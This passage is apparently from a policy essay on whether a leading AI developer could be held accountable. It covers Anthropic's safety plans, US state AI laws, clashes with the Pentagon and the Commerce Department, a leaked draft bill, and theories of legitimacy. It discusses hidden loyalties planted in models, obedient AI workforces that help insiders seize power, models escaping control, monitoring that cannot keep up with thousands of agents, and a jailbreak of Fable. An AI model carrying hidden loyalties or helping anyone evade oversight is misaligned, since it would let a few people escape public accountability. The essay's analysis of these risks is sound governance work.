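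The collective action argument fits some of Anthropic's recommendations much better than others. A company that stops training for six months may well lose its lead to somebody worse. But it would probably not lose much of its lead by preventing its own chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. Strict controls on all staff would slow research somewhat, because researchers like to have access to everything. A rule that applied only to a handful of senior people would slow it far less, and Anthropic could probably have promised one without other companies doing the same.

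In an earlier change, in May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its main security standard had to withstand. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company argued that the biological threats in question came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one added little to the risk. That argument is reasonable if the danger is many amateurs making biological weapons, but it fails for concentration of power, where the danger comes from the few employees with the most access.

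Amodei's complaint about rigid lists, in a footnote to his June essay, is one reply to criticism of all this rewriting. He has a point, because the developers who wrote the first plans in 2023 could hardly have known which tests would matter three years later. Anthropic (2026) builds the same flexibility into its proposals for legislation, whose list of covered risks "may need to be adjusted over time". Not every change has loosened Anthropic's own plan, either. One of the five versions it issued between February and July 2026 gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

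However, if a plan replaces a fixed list with a duty to make "a strong argument" for safety, somebody has to decide which arguments are strong. Anthropic's policy says that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, so third parties should probably be the judges. Amodei's reply therefore supports flexible rules but gives little reason to let the developer apply them to itself.

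### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety plans some legal weight. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to create an offence of this kind. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

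The legally enforceable document may not be the one people have been reading. Anthropic addresses requirements that differ from its policy in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the law. California therefore can't necessarily enforce a promise in a voluntary plan, though a company that lied about its safety practices could still be in trouble.

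The law covers some insider misuse. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An employee's use of a model to make a nerve agent would clearly fall under the first category. An executive's use of AI agents in a cyberattack might not fall under any of the three if the executive personally directed them, because that direction is arguably meaningful human oversight. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

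SB 53 also covers risks from inside the company. The developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties", and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, and it must not punish employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. These provisions are useful against a rogue engineer but less so against a chief executive, whose changes to a model would normally be authorised. An executive who quietly gained influence over a government without injuring anyone would also fall well below the threshold of 50 casualties.

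New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's general approach. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation are up to $1 million, which is small for the companies the law covers, since they earn more than $500 million a year. Both laws could apply to an insider who used AI to make a weapon, but they leave most abuses by the people in charge to ordinary criminal law.

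Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to do this. An auditor takes away some of a developer's power to judge its own compliance. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework won't look for dangers the framework leaves out, including misuse of AI by the company's leaders, unless the company has chosen to cover it. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met more than a year before the first audits are due.

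Amodei wants federal legislation to go further than this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. None of the five is specifically about abuse by a developer's leaders. Embedded evaluators come closest to addressing it, because someone with an employee's access might notice what the executives were doing.

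### Three ways AI could help insiders seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines the most extreme form of insider misuse, in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to take over a country. It considers heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI projects, and identifies three risk factors. The cooperative leader's four conditions (a large lead, cooperation with government, a safety plan it follows, and good faith) address some of these factors much better than others.

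One risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal only to the leaders of an institution. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and AI that obeys the person at the top would remove that need. Good faith means that the cooperative leader's present chiefs won't order a seizure of power, but their successors would inherit a workforce that would carry out such an order. The other conditions don't help much either. None of the three plans in the table treats obedience to the leadership as a danger. A large lead makes an obedient workforce more powerful, and cooperation might only extend its obedience to a president. A developer could train its models to refuse such orders even from itself, but none of the four conditions requires that.

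The second factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users or the public while secretly advancing the interests of one person or group. The cooperative leader does better here, because the people running it would not want hidden loyalties in their models and would have good reason to search for them. But a single employee or a foreign agent might still try to plant one, even if the people in charge act in good faith.

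A plan can help with this second factor if the search is thorough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in one section that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, so the company has at least considered it. Anthropic also set a goal of checking samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and that a later repeat found nothing either. That is a sensible reason to drop a check for glaring inconsistencies like this one, but it gives little reassurance about loyalties that somebody has carefully concealed.

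The last factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. If only a few people can use the best AI for these things, nobody else can match them or even know what to defend against. This factor applies to the cooperative leader almost by definition, because a large lead is a form of exclusive access, and holding back a dangerous model restricts access further.

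Cooperation with government would reduce this problem if officials could also use the model, or at least find out who was using it. Two institutions with access are better than one, provided they don't act together. Risk reports also help a little. Anthropic's August report revealed that the company was using a model called Model 2 internally and did not plan to release it, and said how dangerous Anthropic thought the model was. But the policy only requires such reports to cover threats like misalignment and automated research. It does not require them to disclose what the company's executives have asked the model to do.

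A developer's good faith rules out the most obvious culprits in all three scenarios, but it leaves the means of misuse in place in at least two of them. Those means may be harmless without a motive, but that would be more reassuring if only one developer had them and everyone knew who would control that developer in ten years.

### One executive and three thousand agents

Imagine that the cooperative leader keeps every promise in a safety plan like Anthropic's. It tests its models for weapons knowledge, publishes its reports on time and lets outside reviewers read them. One of its executives has 3,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, and nobody else reviews their work. The agents look for suppliers to buy, draft bills for sympathetic legislators, prepare answers to regulators' questions and predict what each official will accept. All of this is legal, and the agents do exactly what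 the executive wants.

Nothing in the plan would stop this. The agents aren't making weapons, and they aren't misaligned. The risk report would describe the model they run on and how well it behaves. Employees could use the company's channel for reporting breaches of the plan, but this wouldn't be a breach. If the company had reached its "eyes on everything" goal, it would have a complete record of the work, and its monitoring AI would search that record for worrying behaviour. An executive preparing the company's answers to a regulator wouldn't obviously count, because that is a normal part of an executive's job.

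People could not read everything the agents write anyway. If each agent wrote 30 pages a day, the total would be 90,000 pages, which would take 300 reviewers reading 300 pages each. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in the documents for its share sale. Zinner reports that the company says it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses its AI to speed up its own work, and that people may then struggle to understand or control those processes.

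Executives have always directed thousands of people whose work outsiders never see, but those people see it, and any of them can object or talk to a journalist. The 3,000 agents would do neither. If the executive is a good person, the result may be excellent suppliers and sensible bills, but the company would have no better way to detect a bad executive, or a bad mistake by a good one.

The company could and should fix this by adding a sentence to the plan, for instance that a second person must review large internal projects. The example therefore counts only against existing plans, not against planning in general. Anthropic's plan also has a provision for a developer with a large lead. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The delay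 would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the controls on insiders.

That commitment would cover the cooperative leader much better than it covered Anthropic in late 2026, when OpenAI also had very powerful internal models. Under it, the company might well catch the executive with 3,000 agents, if it took "catastrophic risk" to include one person quietly accumulating influence. The commitment would work less well if that person were the chief executive, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether the argument is strong enough.

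## Accountability and cooperation with government

A chief executive who decides whether the company's own safety argument is strong enough isn't accountable for that decision, however honest the reasoning, because accountability takes at least two parties. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in a 2005 article on abuses of power in world politics, also stressed standards, because nobody can judge whether people have met their responsibilities without some agreement on what those are.

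A health inspector holds a restaurant to account in this full sense. The owner has to let the inspector in, and the inspector compares what is in the fridge with the hygiene code and closes the restaurant if the violations are serious enough. Other arrangements look similar but lack part of this. A glass kitchen wall makes the restaurant transparent, but a diner who sees a rat can only leave. An owner who asks diners about hygiene is consulting them, but can ignore their answers. An owner who rings the inspector every month for advice is cooperating voluntarily, which is admirable and probably makes the kitchen cleaner, but the owner is free to stop.

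A leading developer that cooperates voluntarily gives officials plenty of information, perhaps more than any law would get out of it, and officials need that information to use a power to punish sensibly. It also helps them form a judgement, but voluntary cooperation gives them no way to act on a judgement the developer disagrees with. Even having officials to answer to is less secure than it seems, because a developer that cooperates by choice can choose which officials to cooperate with.

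Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 come close to what a cooperative leading developer would offer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could run their own tests before a broad release. It also promised to lend them technical staff and computing power, and to tell them quickly about serious "jailbreaks", which are ways around a model's safeguards. These promises are substantial, but none covers a case in which officials dislike their test results and want the company to hold the model back. Anthropic evidently saw that promises weren't enough, because it added that strong regulation should turn such rules into law for every frontier developer.

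### A check or a partner

People who want the leading developer to work closely with government can argue that only a government could stop the developer. A large lead leaves customers with no alternative, and employees who refuse or leak matter less when AIs can do their work. Only a government can demand documents, impose heavy fines, or send in the police. It will use those powers badly if it doesn't understand the technology, and the easiest way to understand it is to work with the people who build it. On this view, cooperation makes a real check possible.

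The opposing argument is that a state and a large company normally limit each other. The state can regulate or prosecute the company, and the company can sue, refuse to sell, or tell the press what officials asked for. Once the state depends on the company's AI and the company depends on the state's money and protection, each has less reason to object to what the other does, and the two begin to act as a single centre of power.

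*AISN #75*, a June 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that a new executive order from President Trump divided responsibility for testing models among several national security organisations, including the National Security Agency (NSA). It also cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks. If both reports are right, the NSA helps to judge models from a company whose product it uses in cyberattacks. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

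The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about whether a government can check the leader and the second is about whether it would still want to. A government could keep all its powers over a developer but no longer want to use them. So it matters which officials do the checking. A regulator who has no need for the leader's product can say no much more easily than a general who needs it soon.

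The executive is the branch of government most likely to know what the leading developer is doing, because it has the security agencies, can sign agreements, and can act within days. But an agreement with the executive may leave everyone else uninformed. Legislators can't hold hearings about a system they have never heard of, and voters can't respond to it. Courts generally wait for somebody to bring a case, which nobody can do if the system is secret.

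Even within the executive branch, officials may disagree about how to regulate AI, so a developer that cooperates fully with one could displease others. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described such divisions around the president while his AI order was still unsigned. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, favoured little or no regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on models like Mythos, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily.

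### Secrets shared with a few officials

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that telling a few officials could make matters worse. His essay, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, runs roughly as follows:

1. By default, the first AGI will be a secret for some months. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already took about three to nine months to announce a new ability. With AGI they would have more to fear from publicity, including a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown.
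2. The project's leaders will tell the White House, but not the public or Congress.
3. A few dozen people will therefore have the job of finding out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly tiny group will decide which of their warnings to take seriously.
4. This group will probably end up with a misaligned AI that it believes is aligned. If the AI really is aligned, the group will have unprecedented power.

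Kokotajlo explains step 2 by arguing that even leaders with terrible motives would want the president to know about the project. If they hid it and an employee blew the whistle, the White House might shut it down. A president who already knew, and had agreed that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands, would consider the employee a traitor. The cooperative leader would brief the president for much better reasons, but the president would see a whistleblower the same way.

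Accountability to one official is worth much less if that official answers to nobody for the same decision. This project formally has all four parts of accountability, since its leaders answer to a president who can ask them anything, judge the replies and close the project down. But the president now shares the secret, gains from the project's success and would share the blame if it went wrong. Nobody else can hold the president to account for a decision they know nothing about.

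Step 4 is much less certain, since a few dozen people might happen to be very good at their jobs, and Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in the argument. But he gives a good example of how decent people could go wrong. Leaders who had made reckless decisions early on might fear a trial if they gave up power, so they might ask their AI how to avoid one. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify a race, and that the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first. He now thinks that the race is happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted.

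He doesn't want companies to publish the weights, because terrorists could use them. He wants the public to know what the best internal models can do and to see the developer's argument that they are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to any model still in use inside the company. Employees could criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. The same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could point out its mistakes.

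There is a serious security case against such openness. Rivals can learn from a published test result that something is possible, which is often much of the work of achieving it. A foreign intelligence service could bribe any of the ten thousand researchers involved. Some abilities are also dangerous to reveal before others have prepared for them. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 policy framework that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Publishing those before anyone had repaired the software would have been foolish.

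Kokotajlo accepts that openness has such costs but thinks people exaggerate them, because China's government would probably get most of the information by spying anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, while Stalin's spies told him about it. The security case for secrecy is strong for weights, training methods and unpatched software flaws. It is much weaker for the fact that a certain kind of system exists, or for its developers' reasons for thinking it safe. It is weaker still as a reason to keep information from elected legislators, who can hear secrets in closed sessions.

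A commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raised a different objection, that being honest with the president would just move the power from the developer to the president, and that going public wouldn't help much because no existing method faithfully combines the wishes of a whole population. The point about the president seems right. The point about going public asks too much of institutions, since a committee can ask why a company skipped a test without combining everybody's wishes.

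The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Days after the June 2026 executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department then named the company a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds. Anthropic challenged this blacklisting in court and was still fighting it in June, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. By July, Bove thought the company and the government had settled into an uneasy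 truce.

In this dispute, a company, Anthropic, tried to check a government. The case against it is that voters elect politicians, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. A department that has to ask its software supplier which operations are acceptable has lost some control over public policy to a private board. An official could fairly say that the accountable course was to supply the models and let Congress and the courts deal with any abuse.

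But a supplier may normally turn down work, and its refusal doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere. The government can also be bad at checking companies. If the Pentagon had got everything it wanted, a contract with one company could have given it new surveillance powers without a vote in Congress. A company behaves respectably when it refuses, explains its refusal in public and accepts a court's ruling. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei later listed the clash among Anthropic's expensive decisions in favour of safety.

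But this defence depends on there being other suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon could go to OpenAI or Google. If the cooperative leader were years ahead, its refusal would amount to a veto over what the military could do, and its consent would give the military something no other army had. Either answer would be a decision about national policy, so the leader would do better to refuse for now and ask the legislature to decide.

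In his June essay on policy, Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps with an "off switch" controlled by a legal panel or the judiciary. He also wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data from companies for bulk analysis. If Congress passed such laws, these limits would no longer depend on what Anthropic was willing to sell.

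### Eighteen days of export controls

In the second dispute of 2026, the government restrained the company rather than the reverse. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

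Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), promising to obey the order but calling it a misunderstanding. It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a narrow jailbreak. By its account, someone had essentially asked Fable to read a particular piece of software and repair the flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everybody, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic said it did want governments to be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

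The government had an argument too. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered the model without safeguards too dangerous for the public. Fable might be nearly as dangerous if people could easily get round its safeguards, and a government would step in over a comparable risk from any other technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found some support in the public record for the Commerce Department's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but it also found that a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person was unprecedented.

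The legal basis was even weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department applied a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, to nearly all foreigners. The department also had to treat a chatbot's reply as an export, even though users never see Fable's weights or source code and the department had earlier written that potential access alone doesn't count as receiving a technology.

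Of the four parts, Anthropic had someone to answer to and faced consequences within hours. It had much less opportunity to explain itself, and no known standard to meet. A developer can support regulation and still object to being penalised under a standard the government won't disclose.

Other people then tried to hold the Commerce Department to account. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent it twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence it had, whether it had given the developer a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting. On June 23, a customer sued. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments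 had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first.

On June 26 the department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it ended the dispute by lifting the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company's own tests had found that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in the original report. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is favorable, but CAISI was reportedly under orders not to publish, so the public had only Anthropic's account of it.

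Obeying the order was the accountable course. It came from an official with at least an arguable legal power to issue it, the harm from compliance was temporary, and a company that ignores orders it finds badly reasoned is deciding for itself which orders to follow. Anthropic also objected in public, which gave Congress objections it could act on. Earlier, it had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That refusal is consistent with obeying the later order, because an official who makes a request has to expect that it may be refused.

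The way the dispute ended is more troubling, because the two sides settled it in private talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which the department wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic had complained that the process was opaque, and it came out with a closer relationship to the officials who ran it. Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the executive order. Cooperation under such a threat isn't really voluntary, but it isn't required by a law that applies to everyone either. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

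*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), a column published three days after the order, was much harder on the company. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, asked why Anthropic had released Fable if the underlying model was so dangerous, and why it was fighting a government that was doing exactly what Anthropic claimed to want. He found the company's actions understandable as business, but thought its belief in its own commitment to safety was unusual. That belief, he argued, let it pursue its commercial interests, and even challenge the government, with a clear conscience. He added that arguing over whether this model was powerful enough to justify the order missed the point, because the next one, or the one after that, would be.

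Anthropic's reply on process answers part of this, since it wanted a law and received a letter instead. But the problem Thompson identifies applies fully to a cooperative leader. Anthropic had designed the safeguards, judged them adequate, and then judged the jailbreak minor. It may well have been right each time. A developer that sincerely believes it is the safe one will tend to see any official who disagrees as mistaken, and its good faith makes this worse because it feels no guilt that would make it hesitate.

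The episode also shows that in June 2026 a government could clearly still check a leading developer, since one letter was enough to cut off hundreds of millions of people from a commercial product in an evening. But the order concerned foreigners' access, and nothing in its reported terms stopped Anthropic's American researchers from using the models to build the next ones. A leading developer whose power came from using AI internally could have tolerated such an order for a long time.

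### Amodei's case for mutual checks

Amodei's policy essay came out after the Pentagon dispute and shortly before the export order. He trusted neither governments nor companies with full control of AI, so he wanted checks on both. In September he went further in public, Bolt (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, though he still preferred joint governance to sole government control.

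He would base the checks on companies on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test any model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block its release or reverse it. The accompanying framework would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, and would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue.

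The checks on government are less familiar. The government could block a model only over those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. Amodei also suggests that anyone facing hostile government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. This is a clever idea, since a state with much better AI lawyers than anybody else could win cases it ought to lose. If the leading developer cooperates with the government, though, both sides might rely on that company's AI for their legal work.

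Aviation is a good model in some ways because its independent tests, known standards and an agency that can ground planes together supply all four parts of accountability. It also shows how a regulator's closeness to a company weakens oversight. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. A more basic problem is that an unreleased AI model, unlike a plane in a hangar, can be useful to its developer immediately, so a test before release may come too late.

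### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Developers often write proposals for the rules that would govern them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own plan in June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic's bill annoyed people because it seemed weaker than what the company had asked for in public.

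| Question | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The government, with safeguards against abuse of the power | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Who sets standards for outside evaluators? | Governments and industry | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | They stand unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides many of them |

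The court could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and passed the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

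Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators with no licence to lose would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the draft's instructions for the court, which required the judge to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of failing to block it. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Anthropic's June framework had also allowed for a gentle start, but on the understanding that policymakers would adapt the rules as models improved.

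Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and automated research. The court's role also deserves more credit than most critics gave it. In June, an official had switched off a product without having to prove anything to anyone outside the government. Under the draft, the same official would have to present evidence to an independent judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department. This is excellent protection against a capricious government but a poor check on a developer, because the department would have to prove an imminent catastrophe from a technology that the developer understands far better. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's verdict that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

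Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei then answered Calvin, agreeing that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and welcoming harsh criticism of companies as large as his. He defended Anthropic's overall record, arguing that a developer has far more influence over the industry when it is among the leaders. Mowshowitz was pleased to get such a full answer, but didn't think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

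If a cooperative AI company with a large lead gradually came to run the power grid and the tax office at the government's request, it would at no point pose an "imminent" risk of killing 50 people, so the Commerce Department would never have a case to bring.

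## Legitimacy and domination when power is used well

A company that ran the power grid and the tax office well, at its government's request, might never hurt anyone. Some people would still object that nobody gave it the right to be in charge, and others would object to depending on its goodwill. Both objections are much older than AI, and philosophers have worked out fairly precise versions of them.

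### The right to be in charge

Legitimacy is the right to hold and use power over others. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this right from the widespread belief that somebody has it. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for the belief, which he traced to tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in the law (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Belief matters in practice because an institution struggles to get anything done if people think it has no right to exist. But belief can't establish that an AI developer has a right to rule. If it could, the developer could acquire that right by using its chatbot to persuade everyone that it had it.

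Using power well doesn't give someone the right to hold it, just as a stranger who breaks into a badly run bakery has no right to be there even if he bakes excellent bread. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a state is just if the order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so it can be one without being the other. Buchanan and Keohane set a lower bar for legitimacy than for justice, because people disagree deeply about justice and need working institutions to make any progress towards it. By that standard, a cooperative leader doesn't have to be perfect to be legitimate.

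Buchanan and Keohane count an institution as ruling if it makes rules and attaches penalties or benefits to them. A software company can fit this definition, since a hospital that will lose its diagnostic system if it breaks the supplier's usage policy is following a rule of this kind. Most software companies' customers can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms, and a hospital with five suppliers to choose from can treat the policy as just a contract term. But the policy works much like a law when there is only one supplier and the hospital can't run without its system.

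### Consent, votes and results

John Locke thought that nobody could be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". The cooperative leader's customers have agreed to its terms of service, but buying a coding assistant doesn't mean accepting the seller's views on air defence, and people who never bought anything haven't agreed even to those terms. Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a country's government by living there and enjoying its protection. David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he is free to jump into the sea. Hume's objection would be even stronger against a leader whose power reached everywhere, because people would have no other country to move to.

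The leader might appeal instead to what people would agree to if they thought about it properly. Perhaps most reasonable people, offered a choice of developers, would pick the careful one. The philosopher John Simmons objects that such arguments only show that an arrangement is a good idea. He argues that even if having a state is better than having none, a particular state can still lack the right to command people who never actually agreed to it. Hardly any government is legitimate by that standard, which many people take as a reason to doubt it. It would be a bit unfair to call the leader illegitimate for failing a standard that the French state also fails.

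Elections make up for some of this. Somebody who voted for the losing side had the same say as everyone else and can try again in a few years. A private company that wins the AI race has no such authority, since its position comes from investors, customers and luck. Its cooperation with an elected government helps somewhat, because voters choose a president, who appoints the officials who approve the company's plans. But Buchanan and Keohane warn that as such a chain gets longer, the public's influence on how officials use their power can become "merely nominal". An act of Congress that licensed the leader for a fixed term, after a public debate, would be much better evidence of authorisation than a letter of support from a department.

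A national project does better here, because legislators vote on its budget and voters can dismiss the politicians at the top. But they lose this control if the project gains a lead that nobody can challenge, because a later legislature can't then take back the power an earlier one gave it. Only people who were old enough to vote when the project was approved would ever have had a say in it.

The cooperative leader does best on theories that judge power by its results. According to Joseph Raz, someone has legitimate authority over you if following their directives helps you act on the reasons you already have better than your own judgement would. For example, a pilot has reason to avoid other planes, and a controller with radar knows better than she does how to avoid them. An AI developer whose systems really did know best about drug doses or grid maintenance might have authority over those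 things, but not over unrelated matters. Richard Arneson goes further, holding that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, so the right political system is whichever produces the best results. His view would support rule by the cooperative leader if that produced the best results.

This is a serious position, but somebody has to judge the results, and officials who use the leader's models to forecast life without the leader aren't well placed to do so. The position also risks what David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what you should eat, and you would be wise to listen, but her knowledge doesn't entitle her to make you eat it. Raz later accepted part of this point, adding the condition that an authority must not take over matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Under that condition, good results would give the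 leader a strong claim to be heard on many technical questions but a much weaker claim to run a country.

### Voters in one country

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If its government approved the leading developer, even after hearings and votes, the other 96% would have had no say, though the developer's power would affect them too. The export order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and those foreigners could not vote against the politicians responsible. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a deep flaw in democracy as people ordinarily understand it, because a democratic government answers only to its own citizens, not to everyone whose interests it seriously affects.

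International agreement is an imperfect remedy. Dictatorships that sign a treaty can't pass on legitimacy they don't have, and small democracies, which do have it, often have no real choice about signing. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Trade Organization. Staying out would seriously harm a weak state, so its decision to join isn't fully voluntary. A country that needed the cooperative leader's vaccines and cyber defences would be even less free to refuse. A world vote wouldn't solve the problem either, because there is no global electorate with the shared press, courts and institutions that would make one meaningful.

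Buchanan and Keohane therefore settle for a standard that an imperfect institution could meet. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution, and they must be able to withdraw that consent. The institution should not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights. It should do about as much good as any realistic alternative, and it should act in line with its professed goals and procedures. Outsiders should also be able to challenge those goals and get them revised.

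The cooperative leader would do well on avoiding injustice and on matching its conduct to its words, since it keeps to its safety plan. It would do much worse on continuing consent and outside revision. It can rewrite the plan alone, and foreign governments that objected would have no procedure for withdrawing consent, which nobody had asked them for in the first place. A consortium of democracies would do much better, although countries outside it would still have the same complaint. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that need states' consent for their major actions, so a leader that could overpower states would presumably have to pass a stricter test.

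### Gathering the power in the first place

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects to an earlier step, when a project gathers enough power to take over the world. He thinks this is partly illegitimate whatever the project intends to do afterwards. In premises, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A project that gains enough power to take over the world takes power away from every other country, organisation and person, perhaps very suddenly.
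2. It does so without their agreement, whether or not it ever uses the power.
3. Doing this to people wrongs them to some extent, even if they end up happy with the results.
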